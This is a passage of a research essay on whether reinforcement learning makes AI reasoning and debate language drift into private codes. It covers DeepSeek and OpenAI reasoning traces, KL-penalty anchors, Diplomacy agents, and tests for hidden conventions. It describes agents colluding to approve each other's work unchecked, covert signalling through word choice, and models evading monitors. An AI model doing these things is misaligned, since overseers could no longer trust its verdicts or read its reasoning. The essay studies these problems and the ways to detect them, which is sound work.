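Using more copies of the same judge is unlikely to help. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, copies in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with assigned personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The experimenters changed both the models and the personas at once, so they cannot tell which made the difference. Training on the verdicts of identical copies would reward agreement in a group that already tends to follow its majority.

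## Drift observed in the reasoning text of released models

Many released language models write out long reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train them mainly by rewarding right final answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems. If an odd phrase tends to precede right answers, training can reinforce it even if no one else understands it. These models therefore show how language can change when little except earlier training on human text keeps it close to ordinary usage, and they do so at a far larger scale than the translation games. They resemble debate less than those games do, because no second model learns to read the reasoning.

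### Language mixing in DeepSeek's models

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. DeepSeek trained it from a base model with reinforcement learning, without first showing it human examples of reasoning. Responses earned reward for a correct answer and for placing the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning also became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single response. A light KL penalty discouraged the model from diverging from a reference model, but DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how far it moved from the base model.

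According to the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), R1-Zero probably mixed Chinese and English because its base model was trained mostly on text in those languages. Sullivan and Koller are unsure whether this counts as genuine drift, since bilingual people switch languages too. The mixing is good evidence that rewarding a model for its answers does not preserve its style of writing. However, someone who reads both languages could presumably follow much of the text, so it is poor evidence of a private code.

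For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first collected thousands of examples of conversational reasoning for the model to imitate. It then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

language reward = (words in the target language) / (all words in the reasoning).

If 180 of 200 words are in the target language, this reward is 0.9. DeepSeek added it directly to the other rewards. If a right answer is worth 1, writing a tenth of the reasoning in the wrong language lowers the total reward by a tenth as much as getting the answer wrong.

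DeepSeek measured the effect by training a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language reward. The share of words in the target language gradually fell without the reward but stayed stable with it. Accuracy on mathematics was about the same in both runs, while accuracy on coding was slightly lower with the reward. Sullivan and Koller cite this finding as consistent with their theorem that any limit on drift also limits the best achievable reward. A slight loss on one of two tests in one small model is weak support for that, and it doesn't show how much the reward reduced the full-sized R1's performance.

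The reward depends only on which language each word belongs to. The translation speaker that wrote "punk" for "child" would have received the full reward, and so would a random list of English words. Even with the reward, R1 still mixes languages at times, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2025).

### Odd vocabulary in OpenAI's models

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, described unusual vocabulary in the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a report on experiments with small models, gives "vantage", "marinade" and "watchers" as examples. A commenter on the post *The Unintelligibility is Ours* quotes a stranger string, "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". These are all English words, so DeepSeek's language reward would have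 given them the maximum score.

Similar text appeared in GPT-5. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment from an evaluation by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. The fragment includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", followed shortly by the clear "Now final code steps".

Outsiders cannot easily tell how typical such fragments are, because they see few complete transcripts from closed models. One participant in the discussion of *The Unintelligibility is Ours* suspected that people were sharing perhaps the oddest one in a thousand. He withdrew that estimate after others pointed to published word counts, but he still thought the shared examples were selective. In one of those counts, from OpenAI's own alignment tests, the word "Redwood" appeared up to 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens of reasoning, or about once every 3,000 tokens.

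The same discussion quotes a more systematic figure from the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense in the English sentences around them. They were also more common when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops, so some may be a symptom of the model getting stuck.

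### Whether other models can follow the reasoning

Counts of strange words miss fluent text that skips steps or uses familiar words in new senses. Another approach is to test whether the reasoning helps a different model. For *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law-school admission tests. They showed two weaker models longer and longer portions of the reasoning that had led to right answers, and measured how often those models then answered correctly.

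More accurate models tended to produce reasoning that helped the weaker models less, but the correlation was only −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate at 81% and ranked 11th of 12 for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, both at 70%, ranked first and third. The claim in the abstract that the highest-performing models rank lowest is therefore too strong. A low rank also does not prove drift, because the measure penalises terse reasoning that leaves out steps, even if every word has its normal meaning. Roytburg and colleagues left out closed models, including those with the strangest known vocabulary, because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning.

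Sullivan and Koller used a similar test in a more controlled setting, with three small base models and a standard set of grade-school maths problems. They trained each model in two ways, by imitation of written solutions and by reinforcement learning on final answers, with five runs of each. Three outside models then read part of a solution, without the question, and guessed which answer it would reach. In a further test, the other runs of the same model, trained the same way, made the guesses.

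| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Legibility to outside models, compared with imitation | Legibility to its sister runs, compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

A negative number means readers found the text from reinforcement learning harder to follow than the text from imitation. The accuracy before training counts a response as correct if either its first or its last answer is right, because the untrained models kept generating new questions after answering.

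Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and much of its gain came from learning to stop after its answer. Its text was about as legible to outside models after reinforcement learning as after imitation. Llama and Gemma had to learn more, and their text was less legible after reinforcement learning than after imitation. This pattern fits Sullivan and Koller's view that drift accompanies the discovery of new behaviour. But the evidence comes from one set of problems, and Qwen is the only model in the comparison that could already solve most of them.

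The last column works like cross-play. If each run of Llama developed its own usages, the other runs should have trouble interpreting them. But the imitation runs all learned to imitate the same written solutions, so their text would be similar anyway. Some of the gap could reflect that similarity rather than private meanings in the other runs. Simple errors can also look like drift. In one solution, Llama confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Sullivan and Koller treat this as a change in what the words refer to, but it could easily be an ordinary mistake, since the model fails three-quarters of its problems.

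### Shorthand, residue or noise

Some of the odd text could be a private shorthand that helps the model reach the answer in fewer tokens. One commenter on *The Unintelligibility is Ours* compares o3's reasoning before safety training to the notes he keeps on his phone, which evolved over time and which nobody else could read. Such a code is possible in principle. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2026), who prompted models to compress text into a form that people cannot read but models can still use. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trained models to reason in invented tokens. The tokens were equally frequent at first, but after training a few were common and many were rare, as with words in human languages. That pattern alone is weak evidence of a language, since random typing can produce it too. Researchers in both studies deliberately produced the unreadable text, so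 neither study shows that rewarding right answers would produce it.

Another commenter points out that the repeated words in o3's reasoning are hard to reconcile with a useful shorthand, which should be short. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes an attempt to encourage a compressed code by rewarding small models for responses near a set length. With a target of 50 tokens, a model largely stopped calculating. On a problem about a race, it wrote "The result is 14 meters" twice in readable English, and the answer was wrong. Larger models might succeed at this compression.

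Alternatively, the words may be a harmless by-product of training. Reinforcement learning makes a whole successful response more likely, including any part that contributed nothing. If "marinade" appears in enough successful responses, the model can learn to use it habitually. Developers may then pass the habit on by training a new model on an older one's reasoning. One commenter suspects that this explains why GPT-5 sounds like o3, although the two may simply share a base model.

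The small-model experiments also show how random sampling noise can become learned behavior. The experimenters raised the sampling temperature from the usual 1 to 1.5, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often, and added a small bonus for unpredictable text. On grade-school problems, the models wrote more and more nonsense while their accuracy held steady or improved. One response contained fragments of code and several alphabets, but still correctly worked out that an $800 phone less a $240 trade-in leaves $560, which takes seven weeks to earn at $80 a week. With a temperature of 1.3 or without the bonus, the models produced little or no nonsense. In a longer run on a broader set of problems, a model trained at 1.5 kept producing some nonsense even at a temperature of 1.

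In nearly all of these responses, the readable steps were enough to reach the answer, and the experimenters concluded that the models had learned to ignore the nonsense. Deleting it and letting the model continue would test this more strictly. Some of the nonsense tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in runs with different random seeds. An arbitrary code would more likely differ from run to run, so the repetition suggests a quirk of the base model.

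For o3, more than one explanation may be right. A commenter who worked on the study of its vocabulary reports that the long repetitive strings mostly arrived with safety training, when OpenAI trained the model directly on reasoning text. Before that, there was little repetition, but words had already begun to change meaning. He thinks rewarding final answers will normally cause such changes unless developers intervene. His main critic agrees that the repetition probably does nothing useful, but considers o3 an exception, because the reasoning of Gemini, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek models looks much closer to ordinary English. Developers rarely disclose how they trained the reasoning text itself, so this comparison can't establish whether o3 is an exception. Anthropic, for example, trained directly on its models' reasoning until recently, according to the critic, and its newer models still begin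 by learning from the older ones' reasoning.

### No judge learns to read the text

None of this shows a convention between an arguer and a judge. In R1-Zero's training, a program compared the final answer with the correct one and did not evaluate the reasoning. Only the model read the reasoning, using what it had written so far to produce the next token. A word could gain a stable private meaning this way, but no judge's verdict would depend on it.

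DeepSeek avoided model judges for reasoning tasks, partly because models learn to exploit them during long training and partly because retraining the judges takes a lot of compute. R1's later training did include a safety model that scored the reasoning along with the answer. DeepSeek trained this model separately on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, so it resembled a frozen judge.

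A judge in joint training might instead learn what "marinade" had come to mean, as the German translator learned "punk".

### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

In an earlier post about whether models can control their own reasoning text, OpenAI described that text as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the model card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is how well a reader of the reasoning can detect what the model is doing. It can fall even if the language stays the same, for instance if the model leaves out an important step, so the reported decrease is not evidence that Astra's language has drifted.

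OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that models of this class could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding comes largely from tests in which experimenters told the model to evade them. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text.

Some of Astra's reasoning may not be text. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a technique called recurrent depth, which saves computing power but leaves part of the reasoning outside natural language. That part would contain no words for a language-consistency reward to count or a human auditor to read.

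## How well human language works as an anchor

Language-model debaters start out writing human language, and developers often add a KL penalty to keep their writing close to it. The penalty strongly discourages some private codes but has almost no effect on others.

### What the KL penalty charges for

Let π₀ be the reference model, usually a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Let π be the model in training and r(x) the reward for a text x. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the objective as

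J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here E averages over the texts that π writes, and β sets the weight of the penalty. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the same texts, so it is large when the model often writes things that the reference model would rarely write. The model that maximises this objective is

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, one can rewrite the objective as J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every model, and the second is zero only if π equals π*. The best possible score is therefore β ln Z.

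Korbak and colleagues compare this to Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. Without the penalty, the best model would write only the highest-scoring texts, much like the stock answers that ended majority-vote training. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from checkable answers. The formula also stays the same when the reward comes from a judge who has learned a private code.

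Suppose an arguer has checked a claim and tells the judge the result with one word, "valid" or "flawed". Both results are equally likely, and both players earn 1 if the judge reads the message correctly and 0 otherwise. The reference model uses the human word 90% of the time. Now suppose the pair has arrived at the inverted code, in which "flawed" means that the claim is valid. The inverted word earns 1 and the human word earns 0, so the best arguer uses the inverted word with probability

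0.1 · exp(1/β) / (0.1 · exp(1/β) + 0.9).

This is more than half when exp(1/β) is above 9, or equivalently when β is below 1/ln 9, about 0.455. A judge with no penalty of its own does best by reading each word in the sense the arguer uses more often, so it keeps the inverted reading and the code sustains itself. The table shows the results for β = 0.2.

| Reference model's use of the human word | Code the pair has adopted | How often the arguer follows the code | Reward minus penalty |
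|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Human | 99.9% | 0.98 |
| 90% | Inverted | 94% | 0.55 |
| 50% | Either | 99% | 0.86 |

The human code scores much higher than the inverted one, but players using the inverted code can't switch to the human code unless both change. The starting point matters as much as the penalty. If the arguer begins by using the human word 90% of the time and the judge reads English, they would normally settle on the human code.

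That protection disappears when the reference model is equally likely to use either of two words, such as "hence" and "therefore". An arguer can then use the choice to signal its answer for a penalty of β ln 2, or 0.14 at β = 0.2, however long the argument is. If the two answers are equally common, each word still appears half the time, so counting words would not reveal the signal.

Recoding a whole argument incurs a much larger penalty. If the reference model would write a swapped digit one time in a thousand, each swapped digit adds a penalty of β ln 1,000, or about 1.4 at β = 0.2, which is more than the reward for winning. Even at β = 0.01, the total penalty for fifteen swapped digits would exceed that reward. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward, by contrast, would not penalize such a recoding.

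The KL penalty therefore strongly discourages a shared recoding, which an opponent does nothing to prevent. The penalty has little effect on a small mark such as "hence", but an opponent can make that mark useless.

### Tying the judge to human usage as well

In the example, only the arguer was penalized for departing from human usage. Suppose the judge is also penalized, at the same β, for departing from a reference judge that reads each word in the human sense 90% of the time. The inverted code then remains an equilibrium only if β is below about 0.18, instead of 0.455. At β = 0.2, the human code is the only equilibrium.

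*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used this kind of double anchor to get better answers from a language model. The model plays two roles. The generator receives a random instruction to give a correct or an incorrect answer, and picks one from a list of candidates. The discriminator sees only the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both earn 1 point if the guess is right, and the game uses no answer key.

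Jacob and colleagues give the example of a question about the city where Barack Obama was born. The generator and discriminator can earn a perfect score if the generator says "Nairobi" when it is supposed to answer correctly and "Honolulu" when it is supposed to answer incorrectly, as long as the discriminator reads the answers the same way. To avoid such equilibria, they penalise each role for moving away from the language model's initial probabilities. An algorithm then adjusts both roles' probabilities over 5,000 rounds without changing the model's weights, so the method resembles joint training but isn't an example of it.

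On several benchmarks, the method allowed LLaMA-7B to beat the much larger LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B. The game contains no facts, so the gain must come from knowledge the model already had but expressed inconsistently between answering and judging.

The penalty weight in these experiments was 0.1, but the algorithm also halves the reward, so the effect is the same as β = 0.2 in the example above. With two candidate answers and both roles initially 90% in favour of the right one, the inverted code could not survive. If both started at only 80%, the threshold would rise to about 0.23, which is above 0.2, and the code could survive. The anchor is therefore weakest on the questions where the model is least sure, which are the ones people would want debated. The game also confirms the mistake if both roles initially favour "Nairobi".

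### Diplomacy agents with and without human data

The strongest evidence that an anchor can select human conventions comes from the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their orders at the same time. Researchers mostly study the no-press version, in which players cannot talk. An attack often needs support from another unit, and the support order has to match the attack exactly. Two players who would both gain from an alliance must therefore work out who attacks and who supports from the moves on the board alone. Like debate, the game mixes shared and opposed interests, though it has no arguments and no judge.

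In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA purely through self-play. In a two-player version of the game, which has no allies to coordinate with, DORA played 26 games against top human players and scored 78% on average after correcting for luck. For the seven-player game, the researchers put one agent among six copies of another. If the two agents were evenly matched, the lone agent would score 14.3% on average.

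| Lone agent | Six copies of | Lone agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, which learned from human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | A second run of DORA | 7.5% |
| Second run of DORA | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play agent with human-trained move proposals | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent with human-trained move proposals | DORA | 3.2% |

The two runs of DORA differed only in their random seeds, yet each scored well below 14.3% among copies of the other, as one would expect if they had learned incompatible conventions. If one had simply been stronger, it should have scored above 14.3%. The agent with human-trained proposals easily beat SearchBot but also did badly among copies of DORA, so its advantage depended on which agents it played with.

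In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) added a KL penalty to the search an agent runs before each move. Their method, piKL, first trains a network to imitate human players. The agent then looks for orders that maximise its expected score minus λ times its KL distance from the imitator.

With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as well as the imitator did in 226 games held out from the imitator's training, and it scored 1.4 times as much in play. With λ = 0.001, it scored higher than a search without the penalty and also predicted people better. DORA predicted only 29.1% of the orders. In chess and Go, many settings of anchored search made the agent both stronger and more human-like than pure imitation. As in the translation games, keeping an agent close to human behaviour did not have to reduce its performance.

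The guarantee behind piKL is much weaker than these results. An agent's average KL distance from the imitator ends up no larger than D/λ, where D is the highest possible reward. If D is 1 and λ is 0.1, the limit is 10, which would still allow an agent to always choose an order that the imitator would pick once in 22,000 times. The similarity to human play is therefore an experimental finding about this game, and the theorem does not guarantee it elsewhere.

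### A test with people

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) moved the penalty into self-play training and tested the resulting agent, Diplodocus, with people. Diplodocus kept the same human imitator as its anchor throughout training. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, each game had one agent and six anonymous human players, who knew an agent was present but not which player it was.

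Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, while DORA averaged 13%. An agent trained only to play as well as possible against the human imitator averaged 23%. Each agent played 50 games, and the standard errors were about 4 points. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the results don't clearly separate Diplodocus from the agent trained against the imitator. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

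Starting from human games was not enough on its own. Another agent began with networks trained on human games and continued with ordinary self-play, without a penalty. It scored 15% in a mixed pool of agents, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus, and it got worse at predicting human moves as training went on. Language-model debaters are in a similar position if developers rely on pretraining alone.

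Diplodocus was only loosely tied to human play. While planning, it assumed that players had λ values from 0.0001 to 0.1, with the higher values representing players who stayed close to human habits. After the opening turn, it chose its own moves with λ = 0.0001. It probably succeeded with people more because it predicted their responses accurately than because its own moves resembled theirs. The closest equivalent in debate would be to tie the judge firmly to human readings and let the debaters adapt to it. That fits the arithmetic for the double anchor, although a judge that hardly changes is also easier to exploit.

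### Where the penalty stops working

The strength of the anchor depends on β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference model. If a verdict is worth between 0 and 1, optimal training can multiply the odds of a winning text relative to a losing one by at most exp(1/β), compared with the reference model. That factor is about 148 at β = 0.2 and about 2.7 × 10^43 at β = 0.01. A light penalty therefore rules out very little in principle, and the length of training may be the real limit on drift. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their theory offers little help in choosing settings like β.

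Even a heavier penalty can fail if the judge's score has no upper limit and its largest errors are extreme. Suppose one in 100 million of the reference model's texts is wrongly scored at 10,000 by the judge. A model that learns to write such a text once in every 1,000 attempts raises its average reward by 10, at a KL distance of only about 0.01. Its other outputs do not change, so the higher reward reflects no real improvement. This is a good reason to limit the reward from a single verdict. If the score is instead a share of votes between 0 and 1, one text in 1,000 can add at most 0.001 to the average.

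A moving reference, like the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, weakens the anchor too. If developers updated the reference after the pair in the example had adopted the inverted code, the new reference would use the inverted word 94% of the time, and the penalty would discourage a return to English. Restarting the prover from its original weights each round, as Kirchner and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

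*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used no KL penalty when training agents to check each other's work. The trained agents' messages and notes printed in the paper are still in ordinary English, but the training lasted only 12 updates, and the paper measured verdicts and task success, not readability.

More human text does not necessarily make a better anchor either. In the translation game, Lee and colleagues also tried a language model trained on Wikipedia and two collections of captions. The English score was 23.60, compared with 25.05 with a language model trained on only one of the caption collections. Scores varied by about a point between runs, so the difference is uncertain, but the extra text did not raise the score. For debates about specialist code, a model trained on specialist arguments might be a better anchor than a general one.

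The most serious limit is that human language contains falsehoods. A KL penalty has one advantage over the language-model constraint in the translation game, because the reference model's probabilities depend on the question and a fluent but irrelevant sentence would therefore incur a large penalty. But when a debater is assigned a false answer, the reference model has the same assignment and also produces fluent arguments for that answer, so those arguments incur almost no penalty.

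Kenton and colleagues expect debate to hold up better as models improve than constrained optimisation, the family of methods that includes the KL penalty, though they did not measure this. They reason that debate uses the model's own growing ability to help the judge, while a fixed constraint does not grow.

### Tests for a private convention

Developers cannot assume that a penalty has worked, and if they read a sample of debates, they would miss a signal like the choice between "hence" and "therefore". They can use several tests to look for a code without knowing what it is.

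| Test | What a failure suggests | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-play between separate training runs | The success depends on the original partner | Both runs may have learned the same odd habit |
| A judge that played no part in training | The arguments carry something only the trained judge can read, or the new judge is weaker | The new judge may share the old one's errors, or know the answer already |
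| Another model rewrites each argument before the trained judge reads it | The verdict depends on the wording | The code may lie in which facts the arguer mentions |
| New verdicts from people | The arguments are unclear or misleading to people | The text may still carry an extra signal for the judge |

Cross-play is most informative when both mixed pairs are tested. Suppose two arguer-judge pairs from separate runs each reach 90% accuracy, and both fall to 65% when they swap partners. A weak judge can't explain the drop, since each judge did well with its original partner. If only one mixed pair does badly, an unskilled arguer or judge is a more likely cause. In the DORA runs, accuracy fell in both mixed pairs.

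What a pass means depends on the partners. Runs that start from the same base model can share quirks (nonsense tokens such as "Schedulers" appeared under different random seeds), so partners from another developer's model would be a harder test. But failure with a very unusual partner is not a defect in itself. The agent with human-trained proposals did badly among copies of DORA, which doesn't matter for an agent meant to work with people.

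Researchers have studied the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Bakhtin and colleagues report that Hanabi agents trained from scratch through simple self-play do poorly with people, even though the game allows no free conversation. Other-Play (2020) is one of the methods meant to produce compatible partners without human data. By 2022 such methods had some success in simplified settings, but nobody had shown that they could compete with people in large cooperative games. Jacob and colleagues did use human data, and found that anchored search in Hanabi scored much higher than imitation and predicted human moves at least as well.

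A held-out judge, one that played no part in training, must not be used in later decisions either. If developers keep whichever run it rates highest, they are selecting for its weaknesses, and after enough runs it is no longer independent. They should also measure its accuracy on arguments written before training. If it was right 70% of the time on the old arguments and 60% on the new ones, that is evidence of a problem, while a constant 60% may only mean that the questions are hard. A blind judge like the one in Anthropic's trial would show how often a judge can be right without reading the arguments.

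Developers could test for signals in the wording by having a separate model rewrite each argument, making the same claims in different words. This should scramble a signal carried by "hence" and "therefore", so the trained judge's accuracy would fall if it had relied on that signal. Rewriting would probably not remove a convention like the one for "Mike has a hat", because a faithful paraphrase still mentions the hat. It could also damage a careful argument, so developers would need to give the same rewritten texts to a judge that never trained with the arguer and measure how much accuracy it loses.

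The final check on whether arguments are readable needs to come from people whose verdicts did not train the judge. Small effects take many verdicts to detect. In the game with cartoon scenes, a reliable test for the drop from 92% to 88% with human-written captions would need nearly 900 verdicts on each version of the speaker. Human verdicts also need to be compared with the correct answers, because people can understand a misleading argument and believe it.

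### Verified evidence as an anchor

Another kind of anchor ties the verdict to evidence that a program can check, without constraining the wording. Luo and colleagues tested this on pairs of agents. Over ten episodes, each agent solves a task and then accepts or rejects the other's solution. The rule is to accept only after receiving the other agent's complete work log. But logs are usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and each agent can send only five messages of 200 characters, so the rule requires them to reject.

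The agents solve about 87% of their tasks, and each earns 10 points in the game when its verdict matches the facts, so accepting work without the log earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earns 1.3. The agents read this feedback, write private notes and carry them into the next episode. By the sixth episode, every untrained agent had accepted work without the log. Both agents did so in 65.0% of all episodes, which Luo and colleagues call collusion.

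Increasing the penalty for accepting wrong work does not reliably solve the problem. If a correct verdict is worth 1 and an incorrect one −1, then at 87% accuracy the extra penalty for wrongly accepting must be above 11 before rejecting becomes the better choice. At 99% accuracy, it must be above 196. The better the agents are at their tasks, the more an outcome-based reward favours approving work without checking it.

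Their training method rewards each verdict according to the evidence behind it.

| Did the complete log arrive? | Was the work correct? | Reward for accepting | Reward for rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +1 | −1 |
| Yes | No | −1 | +1 |
| No | Either | −1 | 0 |

A program decides whether the log has arrived by searching the messages for its text. The experimenters trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each, and also rewarded it for solving its own tasks. On new task sequences, collusion fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%, while task success barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. When the limits allowed the complete log through and it arrived, the agents accepted the work 92.3% of the time, compared with 92.0% before training, so they had not learned to reject everything.

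In cross-play, a trained agent paired with an untrained partner accepted work without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent paired with another untrained one. The trained agent's low rate therefore did not depend on its partner also being trained.

The experiment is only a partial analogue of joint training, because the untrained agents picked up the habit from feedback in their memory and their weights never changed. The habit also isn't a convention in Lewis's sense, because each agent earns more by accepting regardless of what its partner does, so neither needs to expect anything of the other. Untrained agents accepted nearly as often with a trained partner (69.0%) as with an untrained one (72.5%), which supports this reading. The problem with outcome labels still applies to joint training. A judge that learns only from correct answers, and sees mostly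 correct solutions, can earn a high reward by approving them unread.

In debate, a program could check that a quotation appears in the source, that code passes its tests, or that a cited calculation gives the stated result. A judge could then lose reward for accepting a claim without such support, even if the claim was true. This part of the method needs no answer labels, but the rest does, because the reward for a verdict on a complete log depends on whether the work was correct.

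The checking program can also miss evidence that was sent. In the version where logs could be sent, 36.4% of the trained agents' acceptances that were counted as unsupported had followed a complete log, but its text format was slightly different and the program failed to match it. Even when the program confirms that a log arrived, it does not show that the judge used it. A judge could receive a genuine quotation and still base its verdict on which quotation the debater had picked, as Arthur did with Merlin's numbers. Luo and colleagues exclude rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess, but many of the questions that people would want to settle by debate depend on such evidence.
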